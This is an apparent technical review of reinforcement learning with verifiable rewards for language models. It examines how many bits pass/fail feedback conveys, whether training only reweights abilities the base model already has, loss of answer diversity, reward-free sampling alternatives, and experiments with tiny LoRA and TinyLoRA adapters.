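Low pass rates also make updates erratic. With a pass rate of 0.1%, 1,000 attempts produce one pass on average, but about 37% of such batches contain no passes and about 26% contain two or more. The update is either almost nothing or a large push towards whatever a lucky attempt contained. With a pass rate of 50%, the number of passes would nearly always fall between 450 and 550, and accidental features of the passing attempts would mostly cancel out. Patel notes that pretraining has the reverse problem. Late in pretraining, much of the remaining error comes from text that nobody could predict, such as a stranger's favourite colour.

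Patel concludes from this that RLVR was bound to look like elicitation, bringing out abilities the pretrained model already had. The model would have learned almost nothing from pass/fail verdicts on a task it couldn't sometimes pass beforehand.

This holds for any single task at the moment training on it starts. The model may still get beyond what it could do before RLVR, because practice on easier tasks may raise its pass rate on harder ones. Patel recommends ordering tasks by difficulty for this reason, and mentions a case in which reinforcement learning found a new strategy. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's lab DeepMind, made an unexpected move, the 37th of a game against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had trained by playing against itself, an opponent of equal strength, which kept its chance of winning near 50%. Whether RLVR only elicits existing abilities therefore depends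 on whether a series of tasks leads from what a model can do to what it can't, which the bit count doesn't measure.

### Ord's prediction about breadth

Reinforcement learning has clearly made models much better at mathematics and programming. Ord explains this by arguing that a shortage of information reduces the breadth of a model's abilities but not their depth. On this view, RLVR should keep producing very strong abilities in the areas developers train on, but with fewer improvements elsewhere.

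Ord writes that pretraining exposed models to thousands of subjects nobody had in mind, from Ming dynasty politics to Harry Potter fan fiction. As a result, GPT-3 and GPT-4 arrived with abilities their developers hadn't known about, and a better score on one subject was a sign of progress on others. Ord expects RLVR to produce far fewer unexpected abilities, and thinks high scores on the chosen benchmarks will mean less than they used to. Ord cites DeepMind's game-playing systems as precedents. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder for a system to learn another, and a program that could beat any human at Go couldn't play noughts and crosses.

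Patel suggests how this could happen. A model might solve a problem by working out a good approach, or by matching the problem to a familiar type and applying the usual trick. The trick appears far more often in the model's attempts. If it passes the tests, training makes it even more common, and the model works out an approach less often. This could explain why a model can excel at programming contests but leave obvious future problems in a large codebase.

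Ord offers the prediction as a best guess, which seems the right level of confidence. The Go and Atari programs began with no knowledge of anything else, so their narrowness may be weak evidence about a model trained on much of the internet. A small number of bits can also produce a broad change. For example, "Check your answer before you submit it" takes few bits to specify and helps with almost any task. Experiments that measure whether gains carry over to other tasks test the prediction more directly than counting bits does.

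### Comparing bits about text with bits about success

Ord and Patel both acknowledge limits to the comparison. Ord says the figures are ceilings, so a model may not learn more in practice from a method with a higher one. A developer could raise the ceiling by scoring partial success. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could convey up to 32 bits, though Ord doubts a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Patel discusses rewarding promising early steps in an attempt that later fails, and notes that DeepSeek found such rewards hard to build.

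The more damaging concession is Patel's explicit statement that the two kinds of bits in Ord's ratio aren't comparable. The ratio counts a bit about the exact wording of a hasty online comment as equal to a bit about whether a program works. Pretraining text often contains instructions for a task, but it lacks the reasoning that would teach a model to correct its own mistakes. Patel adds, however, that the more valuable bits are available only in the narrow range of pass rates where verdicts convey much information. Millidge's answer that a few bits are enough builds on the same concession.

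Two sets of experiments help distinguish the claim that RLVR delivers few bits from the inference that it can't teach much. Both use adapters, small trainable add-ons that Thinking Machines expected to be large enough to store everything RLVR teaches. The company estimated that a model absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token from RLVR than from supervised training when its attempts run to thousands of tokens. In supervised training, the smaller adapters eventually fell behind, as if they had run out of capacity. In RLVR on maths problems, training the smallest adapter worked as well as training all of Llama-3.1-8B. This supports Ord and Patel's claim that RLVR delivers few bits.

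Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They adjusted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training only 13 numbers, each of which changed many of the model's weights at once in a random pattern chosen beforehand. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers hold 208 bits. RLVR on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. With 120 numbers, the model scored 95% with RLVR and 84% with supervised training.

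Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of training forces a model to store. A worked solution doesn't mark which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the phrasing along with the method. In RLVR, the irrelevant features average out over many samples.

Their training run made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, which produced 90,000 verdicts. The resulting change to the model fits in 208 bits. By Ord's measure, pretraining provides as much information in about 70 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. Because the measure equates this improvement with so little web text, it is a poor guide to how much a model's performance can change.

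Some of the 15-point gain may come from learning to present answers as the checker expects, because elsewhere the paper cites another team's measurement of 88.2% for the untrained model on GSM8K. That explanation fits the results on harder problems less well. Across six maths benchmarks, training 196 numbers produced 87% of the average gain from full training. Llama models needed larger updates than Qwen models to reach the same GSM8K scores, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

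The experiment also gives Patel some support. An update of 208 bits cannot hold a body of new mathematics, so it must mostly have changed how the model used what it already knew. The result therefore counts against inferring small gains from few bits, but it is consistent with the view that RLVR mainly elicits abilities the model already has.

Patel has since changed his mind about whether the shortage is a bad thing. In his 2026 essay on AIs learning on the job, he still claims that reinforcement learning conveys much less information per sample, but says this may be an advantage, because training changes the model only as much as success requires and overwrites less of what it knows. He still doesn't think pass/fail verdicts are enough. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) repeats that a model needs some initial chance of finding the right answer. For learning on the job, he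 favours on-policy self-distillation. After a long working session, the developer trains the original model to match the predictions that the same model makes with the whole session in view. This corrects the original model at every token and doesn't require a verifier.

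## The view that reward only reweights what the model could already do

On the reweighting view, RLVR makes a model's correct answers more frequent but doesn't add new ones. The 208-bit update that raised a model's score on school maths fits this view. The best-known experimental evidence for it comes from Yue and colleagues, who showed that base models often solve more problems than their RLVR-trained versions when both get hundreds of attempts at each problem.

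### The best policy under a penalty for change

Many RLVR methods, including DeepSeek's, penalise a model for drifting away from a reference copy. If the reference is the base model, the ideal result of training follows from a short derivation. Let $a(y)$ be the probability that the base model writes attempt $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability after training. The training objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{a(y)}$$

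The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The policy that maximises $J$ is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange to get $r(y) = \beta \ln(\pi^*(y)/a(y)) + \beta \ln Z$. Putting this into the objective gives

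$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

$Z$ is the same for every policy. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, passing attempts gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling and failing attempts gain nothing. A base pass rate of $p$ becomes

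$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000.

| Base pass rate | Best pass rate at β = 0.1 | Cost of always passing (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95.7% | 10.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 68.8% | 13.3 |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 19.9 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite |

Ideal training on pass/fail feedback multiplies the probability of every passing attempt at a given problem by the same number. If nine in ten of the base model's passing attempts use algebra and one in ten uses geometry, the trained model's passing attempts will be split the same way.

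An attempt with a probability of zero stays at zero, but *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a real language model gives some probability to every finite text it is allowed to write. So the formula doesn't rule out any correct answer. With β = 0.05, a pass rate of one in a million would become 99.8%. The obstacle is that training has to sample a success before it can reinforce it.

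### What reweighting costs in bits

As β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches the base model with every failing attempt removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the filtered model and shows that no other policy that always passes is closer to the base model.

Each passing attempt goes from probability $a(y)$ to $a(y)/p$, so it becomes $1/p$ times as likely. The KL divergence between the two distributions is the average logarithm of that ratio. Since the ratio is the same for every passing attempt, the divergence is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits per prompt, or about 10 bits at a pass rate of 1 in 1,000. Raising that pass rate to 90% instead of 100% would require a divergence of 8.5 bits.

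Someone with a verifier could sample from the base model until an attempt passed and get the same answers without training, but this would take 1,000 attempts on average. Training avoids that search each time the problem comes up, so reweighting can be very useful even if it adds nothing new. The training needed also doesn't simply add up across prompts, because one habit can raise the pass rate on thousands of them.

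### Yue and colleagues' comparison

If RLVR only reweights what a base model could already do, the base model should be able to match its trained version given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this in mathematics on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also tested two models trained on programming problems and one trained on geometry problems with diagrams.

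Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens on the maths problems. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours more likely tokens, and discarded the least likely tokens at each step. They generated 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem on most benchmarks.

The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than the trained model with 128 attempts per question. The pattern was the same on programming and visual problems.

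In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
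| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on the training problems quadrupled while coverage fell slightly. Between steps 150 and 450, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems.

The choice of algorithm made little difference. The team compared six policy-gradient methods: PPO, GRPO (the group-relative method that DeepSeek used), Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO. Their pass@1 scores on the test problems ranged from 23.8% to 28.1%, and their pass@256 scores from 67.0% to 69.7%. Three of the six scored slightly above the base model's pass@256 of 69.1%, so training doesn't always reduce coverage. But all six had pass@1 scores more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

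The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as their base models. On the 30 AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

### Whether the base models really solved the problems

Lucky guesses become likely when a model attempts a math problem many times. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that a model could sometimes get right without any reasoning and found a similar pattern on the remaining 18 of the 30.

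They also read the models' reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems each had solved, those with a pass rate below 5%. The base model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. This is good evidence that the base model's successes on school maths mostly came from correct reasoning.

The evidence is thinner on harder problems. On the AIME, the base model had valid reasoning on five of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model on four of six. The paper prints as correct a base model solution to a problem about what 900 residents own, but the solution contains two arithmetic mistakes. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later writes 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancel, giving the right answer, 73. The final equation is sound, but a strict marker wouldn't accept the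 solution. Programming results mostly avoid the problem of correct answers from faulty reasoning, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

In a separate test, Yue and colleagues measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model. They used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, they drew 16 attempts from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its trained version. The trained model's attempts had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own attempts, so they were quite typical of the base model's output.

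Researchers who measured perplexity on two problems concluded that the reasoning paths were already present in the base model. Two problems are a small sample, and because perplexity averages over tokens, it can hide a rare but decisive step. A single token with a probability of one in a million would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token attempt by only about 1.4%. A solution could therefore depend on a step the base model would almost never take and still have ordinary perplexity.

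### The contrast with distillation

DeepSeek used distillation to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. The same base model trained with RLVR did not show this advantage. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore learn abilities the base model lacked, so its size wasn't what limited RLVR.

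However, distillation needs a stronger teacher, which a frontier developer may not have. It also doesn't explain where the teacher's abilities came from. DeepSeek-R1 had been trained with reinforcement learning, and Yue and colleagues didn't compare it with its base model.

They limit their conclusion to current methods. They leave open whether more training could make a model surpass its base model, and suggest that better exploration, or agents that act repeatedly and learn from the results, might do so. In one of their tests, raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 improved pass@128, but the base model still scored higher.

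### Problems gained and problems lost

A model's pass@k score can stay the same even if the model stops solving some problems and starts solving others. Wu and colleagues therefore compared models on each problem separately, allowing up to 8,192 attempts in mathematics. They define a model's empirical support as the set of problems it solves at least once.

Their main example was ProRL-1.5B, which Nvidia trained for an unusually long time with methods meant to keep its attempts varied. Across mathematics, programming, science and factual questions, ProRL and its starting model both solved 2,400 problems. ProRL gained 36 problems that the starting model had missed and lost 163 that it had solved. A later version gained 48 and lost 175. Losses exceeded gains in every model the team tested, but the gap was much smaller in some larger ones. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost 23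 of the nearly 2,500 problems its starting model had solved and gained 16.

Even if RLVR only reweighted what the model could already do, the benefit was large, because it made an ability that was almost useless in practice reliable. On puzzles that involve colouring a graph with 20 points, ProRL solved 88% with one attempt. Its starting model solved none with one attempt and needed 4,096 attempts to reach 90%.

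The number of lost problems may overstate the damage. ProRL's final answers were much less varied than its starting model's, and a model that gives many different answers has more chances to hit the right one by luck. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false passes can matter with thousands of attempts. A problem can also count as lost when its pass rate is still above zero, since 8,192 straight failures are consistent with a pass rate of about 1 in 2,700.

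They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of problems in two ways, with RLVR and with supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, RLVR scored 40.8% with one attempt and supervised fine-tuning scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, RLVR scored 55.1%, below both the base model at 63.2% and supervised fine-tuning at 66.9%. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while RLVR reduced it on four.

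### Why training reduces variety

Ideal reweighting can't cause these losses. Wu and colleagues prove that it doesn't lower pass@k for any k, because it only raises the pass rate on each problem. So real training must also be doing something else.

In Dymetman's explanation, the reward does not favour variety because, without a penalty for change, a model that always repeats one correct solution earns exactly as much as one that uses a hundred different ones. A small penalty makes the filtered model the best choice in theory, but a real model may be unable to represent it. Memorising one correct solution is easy, but keeping every correct solution in its original proportion requires the model to coordinate all the choices it makes while producing a solution.

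He demonstrates this with a toy model that writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 sequences pass. The model's choice of last symbol depends only on the middle one, so it can pass reliably only by repeating the same symbol throughout. Training puts 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1.

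Another version of this toy model stays much closer to the filtered model and keeps more variety, but it passes only 39% of the time. Dymetman also tested a toy model that took both earlier symbols as input, so it could represent the filtered model exactly. Training still collapsed when β was very small. He presents the extension to large language models as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

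In one of Yue and colleagues' tests, adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. By Dymetman's reasoning, so small a penalty should do little to protect variety, but that doesn't explain why adding it made pass@128 worse.

Sampling adds to the problem because a model is rewarded most often for the correct solutions it already produces most often, as Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGPO*. Suppose one correct method appears in 20% of attempts and another in 1%. In the simplest model of policy-gradient training, each method has one adjustable score, which rises in proportion to how often the method appears, so the common method's score rises 20 times as fast. Ideal reweighting would instead multiply both probabilities by the same factor. In a group of 16 attempts, the rarer method is absent about 85% of the time, and any reward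 for the common method then lowers the rarer method's probability further.

Developers can counteract this loss of variety by changing the training objective. Xu and colleagues give more weight to rare successes and less to common ones, and report better pass@k on five maths benchmarks. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, train directly towards the filtered model. Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce variety. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* found that pass@k deteriorated rapidly during supervised fine-tuning and did not recover with reinforcement learning afterwards. This differs from Wu and colleagues' result, so the effect of supervised fine-tuning on coverage probably depends on the data and the model.

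### Matching RLVR without verdicts

If a base model already assigns a higher probability to its correct solutions than to its wrong ones, favouring its most likely attempts might be enough to improve its results. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, without training the model or using a verifier. They raised the probability of each complete attempt to the fourth power and rescaled the results, so an attempt that was twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely.

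This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose a model produces one solution with probability 0.44 and two others, which share a different opening, with probability 0.28 each. The shared opening is more likely overall, at 0.56, so sharpening the choice of opening selects it 72% of the time. Sharpening complete solutions selects the first opening 75% of the time, because it leads to the most likely solution.

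Nobody can list every possible attempt, so Karan and Du approximated the sharpened distribution. Their program repeatedly picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities. On MATH-500, this generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. These are the percentages correct for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one final answer per problem:

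| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| RLVR on maths problems | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH-500, low temperature alone recovered about two-thirds of RLVR's gain. Karan and Du's method recovered 87% and also kept the base model's coverage at large k. So for this model, most of RLVR's gain on these problems required no information from a verifier.

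Other results are less impressive. Karan and Du's method also beat RLVR on Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model, but RLVR had raised that model's MATH-500 score only from 40.0% to 40.6% and had lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the same sampling method on three base models and found that it gained only 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 over ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. RLVR still scored about 8 to 12 points higher. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) approximated the sharpened distribution more accurately and found that sampling from it beat low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suited the task.

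These results weaken the claim that RLVR only makes a model more likely to give the answers it already gives most often, but they don't refute the broader reweighting view. Pass/fail verdicts can raise the probability of a correct solution that is unlikely under the base model, while Karan and Du's method would make that solution even less likely.

### Gains from uninformative rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could improve when trained with random rewards, and also tested other poor rewards. Rewarding wrong answers raised the model's MATH-500 score by 24.1 points and rewarding only answer format raised it by 13.8, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model must already have had the ability behind its gains from random rewards.

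One candidate is the model's habit of reasoning in code, often accurately even without running it. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training on uninformative rewards raised the share of attempts that reasoned in code from about 65% to over 90%.

Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, the part of the update rule that limits how far one update can shift a probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a 1% probability reaches it at 1.2%, but one with a 90% probability can never reach it. The limit therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so random rewards strengthen what the model already tends to do. Gupta and Joshi report that another study calculated that this bias was too small to have such an effect and instead attributed the gains to the strength of the model.

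Some of the improvement may also come from underestimating the base model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that putting problems in Qwen's official chat format substantially lowered the base models' scores, so training could raise those scores just by getting the models used to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should be credited with better reasoning only if the trained model beats the base model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

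Random rewards can't explain RLVR's gains in general. Gupta and Joshi report that the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, and that only correct rewards gave stable improvements on a benchmark the model couldn't have seen in pretraining. The experiments show that a higher score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a model learned from pass/fail feedback.

### Has not, cannot yet, and never could

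People often conflate three claims about RLVR: that it hasn't added abilities in small open experiments, that current methods can't add them, and that no method of training on pass/fail feedback could.

The experiments by Yue, Wu and their colleagues give decent support to the claim about small open models. Trained models solved only a few problems that their base models couldn't, and usually lost the ability to solve a larger number. But some later papers report larger gains from experiments with other tasks and longer training.

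It is much less certain that current methods can only reweight what the model could already do. Yue and colleagues' models had at most 32 billion parameters, and their own runs lasted up to 450 steps, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400. Most of the tasks required a single answer, with no chance to act, see what happened and try something else. The similar results from six algorithms show that small changes to the update rule don't matter much, but they are little evidence of what much longer training, harder tasks or richer environments would do.

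The reweighting formula doesn't imply that no method could ever work. A Go program that plays random legal moves gives some probability to every game that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, won. In that sense, AlphaGo Zero's training only reweighted random play, yet it produced a program that could beat any human. So saying that an ability was "already in the base model" is informative only if you also say how many attempts the model was given. Practice on easier problems may also enable a model to solve harder ones, and comparing pass@k before and after one training run can't rule that out.

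## The view that a few well-aimed bits are enough

Millidge accepts that RLVR supplies far fewer bits than pretraining, but argues that it works anyway because its feedback depends only on whether the answer is right. Most of pretraining's bits are about other things, because pretraining adjusts a model to predict every token, and most tokens in a solution have little bearing on whether the answer is right. On this view, RLVR needs few bits because it moves an already strong model only a short way in the right direction.

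### How verdicts pick out what matters

Suppose a model checks its answer in half of its attempts, and checking raises the pass rate from 40% to 60%. Half of the attempts also use British spelling, which has no effect on the pass rate. The overall pass rate is 50%, so each pass has an advantage of +0.5 and each fail has an advantage of −0.5.

In a group of 16 attempts, the eight with a check have a total advantage of +0.8 on average, but chance typically shifts that total by about 1.4 in either direction. Over 1,600 attempts, the total for checking is about +80, give or take 14, while the total for British spelling is 0, give or take 14. That difference is large enough to distinguish the useful habit from the irrelevant one. Supervised training on worked solutions by a British author who always checks would strengthen both habits, and more solutions by the same author wouldn't show which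 one mattered.

Morris and colleagues explain their 13-parameter result in the same way. Some theory also supports the claim that the bits are well aimed. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that popular algorithms with pass/fail rewards all increase the probability of a correct answer, or some quantity that rises with it.

Millidge describes the pass/fail verdict as pure signal, though possibly with high variance. As the example shows, it takes many attempts to average out that variance.

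Millidge also has a more speculative explanation for why gains come quickly. Late in pretraining, the noise from learning many things at once keeps the model from making finer improvements. When developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, errors drop quickly and then level off. Millidge suggests that RLVR produces a similar drop for one kind of task, but gives no measurements of the noise.

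### Large gains in tens of steps

Millidge finds simple bit counting hard to reconcile with the speed of RLVR, which can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. Published gains have been nearly as fast. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B on competition maths and raised its accuracy on held-out problems by 26.4 percentage points in 40 steps. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), the first pass through the training problems produced around 80% of the final gain for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Progress can be slower on harder work. For *iCoder-27B* (2026), a model for industrial code such as chip designs, roughly the first hundred steps produced 59% of the gain.

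The number of training steps is a poor measure of feedback, because one step may use 16 attempts or several thousand. In a Stanford student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 100 steps of 16 attempts each. Accuracy on 100 held-out maths problems rose from about 37.5% to 52%. The run used 1,600 pass/fail verdicts, which at one bit each can convey at most 200 bytes.

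Akgül and colleagues used even less feedback. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, takes a few hundred attempts by the base model, marked right or wrong, and trains only at the points where the model was most uncertain about the next token. It matched or beat models trained with full reinforcement learning across six maths benchmarks. The method still depends on right/wrong marks, although they call it free of reinforcement learning.

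These results support Millidge's claim that a few bits can produce a large gain. They are also consistent with the limit of one bit per verdict, which doesn't imply that a 14-point gain needs more than 1,600 bits.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own successes

Millidge's other main evidence is that RLVR beats repeated supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts. Fine-tuning computes an error at every token, so Millidge reasons that, judging by bit counts alone, fine-tuning should win easily.

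That prediction doesn't follow, because the model wrote those attempts itself, so their tokens contain no information about the verifier's rule beyond the fact that they passed. One fine-tuning step on fresh successes is a policy gradient step that uses the raw reward instead of the advantage, with a multiplier of 1 for each pass and 0 for each fail. Both methods use the same verdicts, and for any one problem their updates point in the same direction on average.

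Subtracting the pass rate $p$ from the reward makes the update less noisy. If passing and failing attempts have gradients of similar size, the subtraction multiplies the update's variance by about $1-p$. This removes about 90% of the variance on a problem the model passes nine times in ten, but only 10% on one it passes once in ten.

Experiments disagree about how much RLVR outperforms fine-tuning on successes. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on an invented task of filtering and transforming a range of integers, then reporting a count, sum or median. Group-relative training scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher than fine-tuning on successes with the same problems and verifier, even though Chaudhry tuned the settings only for fine-tuning.

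However, the fine-tuning data came from a single round of sampling from the base model, which mostly solved easy problems. Only 595 of the 7,961 successes in the mixed-difficulty set came from hard problems, while 85% of the gain from group-relative training was on hard test problems. When Chaudhry sampled again from the updated model, for three rounds in total, fine-tuning closed 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap.

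Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, drew new attempts at every iteration and found almost no gap between training only on successes and group-relative training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on three maths benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 56.1% with the first method and 56.3% with the second. On a small Llama model the scores were 27.6% and 28.4%. Training only on successes was faster for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but the model's attempts soon became less varied and group-relative training overtook it.

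Fresh attempts therefore probably explain much of the advantage that Millidge attributes to the objective. Xiong and colleagues' results also support this. Their fine-tuning reached 56.1% when they corrected for attempts from slightly older versions of the model and limited large changes, but 52.3% when they did neither.

### What Millidge concedes

Millidge agrees that RLVR couldn't teach a model a language from scratch. Learning a language takes far more bits than pass/fail verdicts supply, and an untrained model would almost never pass. Earlier reinforcement learning systems that learned Atari games from scratch needed enormous amounts of play for the same reasons.

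Pretraining therefore has to raise the pass rate to a workable level first, as Patel also argues. For harder tasks, developers add mid-training, a stage in which the model learns from text that resembles the behaviour they want. Millidge argues that this increases the chance of an early success and reduces how much RLVR has to change the model.

The concession makes the argument harder to test. The claim that a few bits are enough when the model is only a few bits away from success is true by definition unless someone can measure that distance independently. Experiments with very small adapters come closest to measuring it.

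### Adapters with three million parameters

The usual adapter is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each weight matrix $W$ of the original model frozen and adds a correction:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are the trainable matrices and $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. At rank 1, the smallest setting, $B$ has one column and $A$ has one row. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, that means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

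Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B with adapters of different ranks on two sets of maths problems, MATH and GSM8K. It chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its maths, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Training the rank-1 adapter, which had about 3 million parameters (less than 0.04% of the model), reached the same peak accuracy as training every parameter. The verdicts in the MATH run could convey at most 320,000 bits, so the adapter had to store at most about a tenth of a bit per parameter.

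The result held for Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder collection. Adapters of every size and full training, each at its best learning rate, improved almost identically, including on AIME problems outside the training set. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) also produced competitive reasoning models by training only adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

A small adapter can be enough even when rewards carry more bits than a pass/fail verdict. Gernitis compared one verdict per attempt with a score for every reasoning step and a score for every token, the last based on a larger model's predictions. Rank 1 did about as well as full training in all three cases. With token-by-token scores, for example, accuracy was 42.7% at rank 1 and 42.0% with full training. If small adapters were enough only because verdicts carry few bits, the rewards with more bits should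 have needed larger adapters.

This weakens the case for a link between adapter size and bits learned, but doesn't rule one out. The runs were short, so even the densest rewards may not have filled a rank-1 adapter's capacity, and a test of only 100 problems can't detect small differences.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris and colleagues designed TinyLoRA to go far below the size of a rank-1 adapter. Its update is

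$$M = v_1P_1 + \cdots + v_uP_u, \qquad W' = W + U\Sigma M V^\top$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition of the frozen matrix $W$, which ranks the directions in which $W$ acts from strongest to weakest. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest two. $M$ is a two-by-two matrix that mixes these two directions. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains the entries of $M$ directly. TinyLoRA instead builds $M$ from fixed random matrices $P_i$ and trains only their multipliers $v_i$.

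TinyLoRA adjusts 196 weight matrices in Qwen2.5-7B, so one multiplier for each makes 196 trainable parameters. Sharing each multiplier among about 15 matrices reduces this to 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes.

RLVR reached 91% on GSM8K by training 13 parameters of this kind, compared with 83% for supervised fine-tuning. RLVR gained about 4 points from a single parameter, while supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million.

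The size of these gains is uncertain because the paper gives two scores for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. The text gives 76%, but a table gives 88.2% and lists 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The text may contain a mistake, or the scores might differ because the table's baselines come from another team that used different prompts or scoring. Training 13 parameters adds 15 points over the lower baseline but only about 3 over the higher one, and supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters leaves the model below the higher baseline.

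The two models in the comparison also differed in more than training method, because the supervised model learned from solutions it hadn't written, while the RLVR model learned from its own attempts. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on the model's own outputs might give different results.

Results on harder problems are more informative. These are average scores on six maths benchmarks, including GSM8K:

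| Model | Parameters trained | Before | After | Full training | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 32.7 | 37.1 | 48.0 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 252 | 32.7 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
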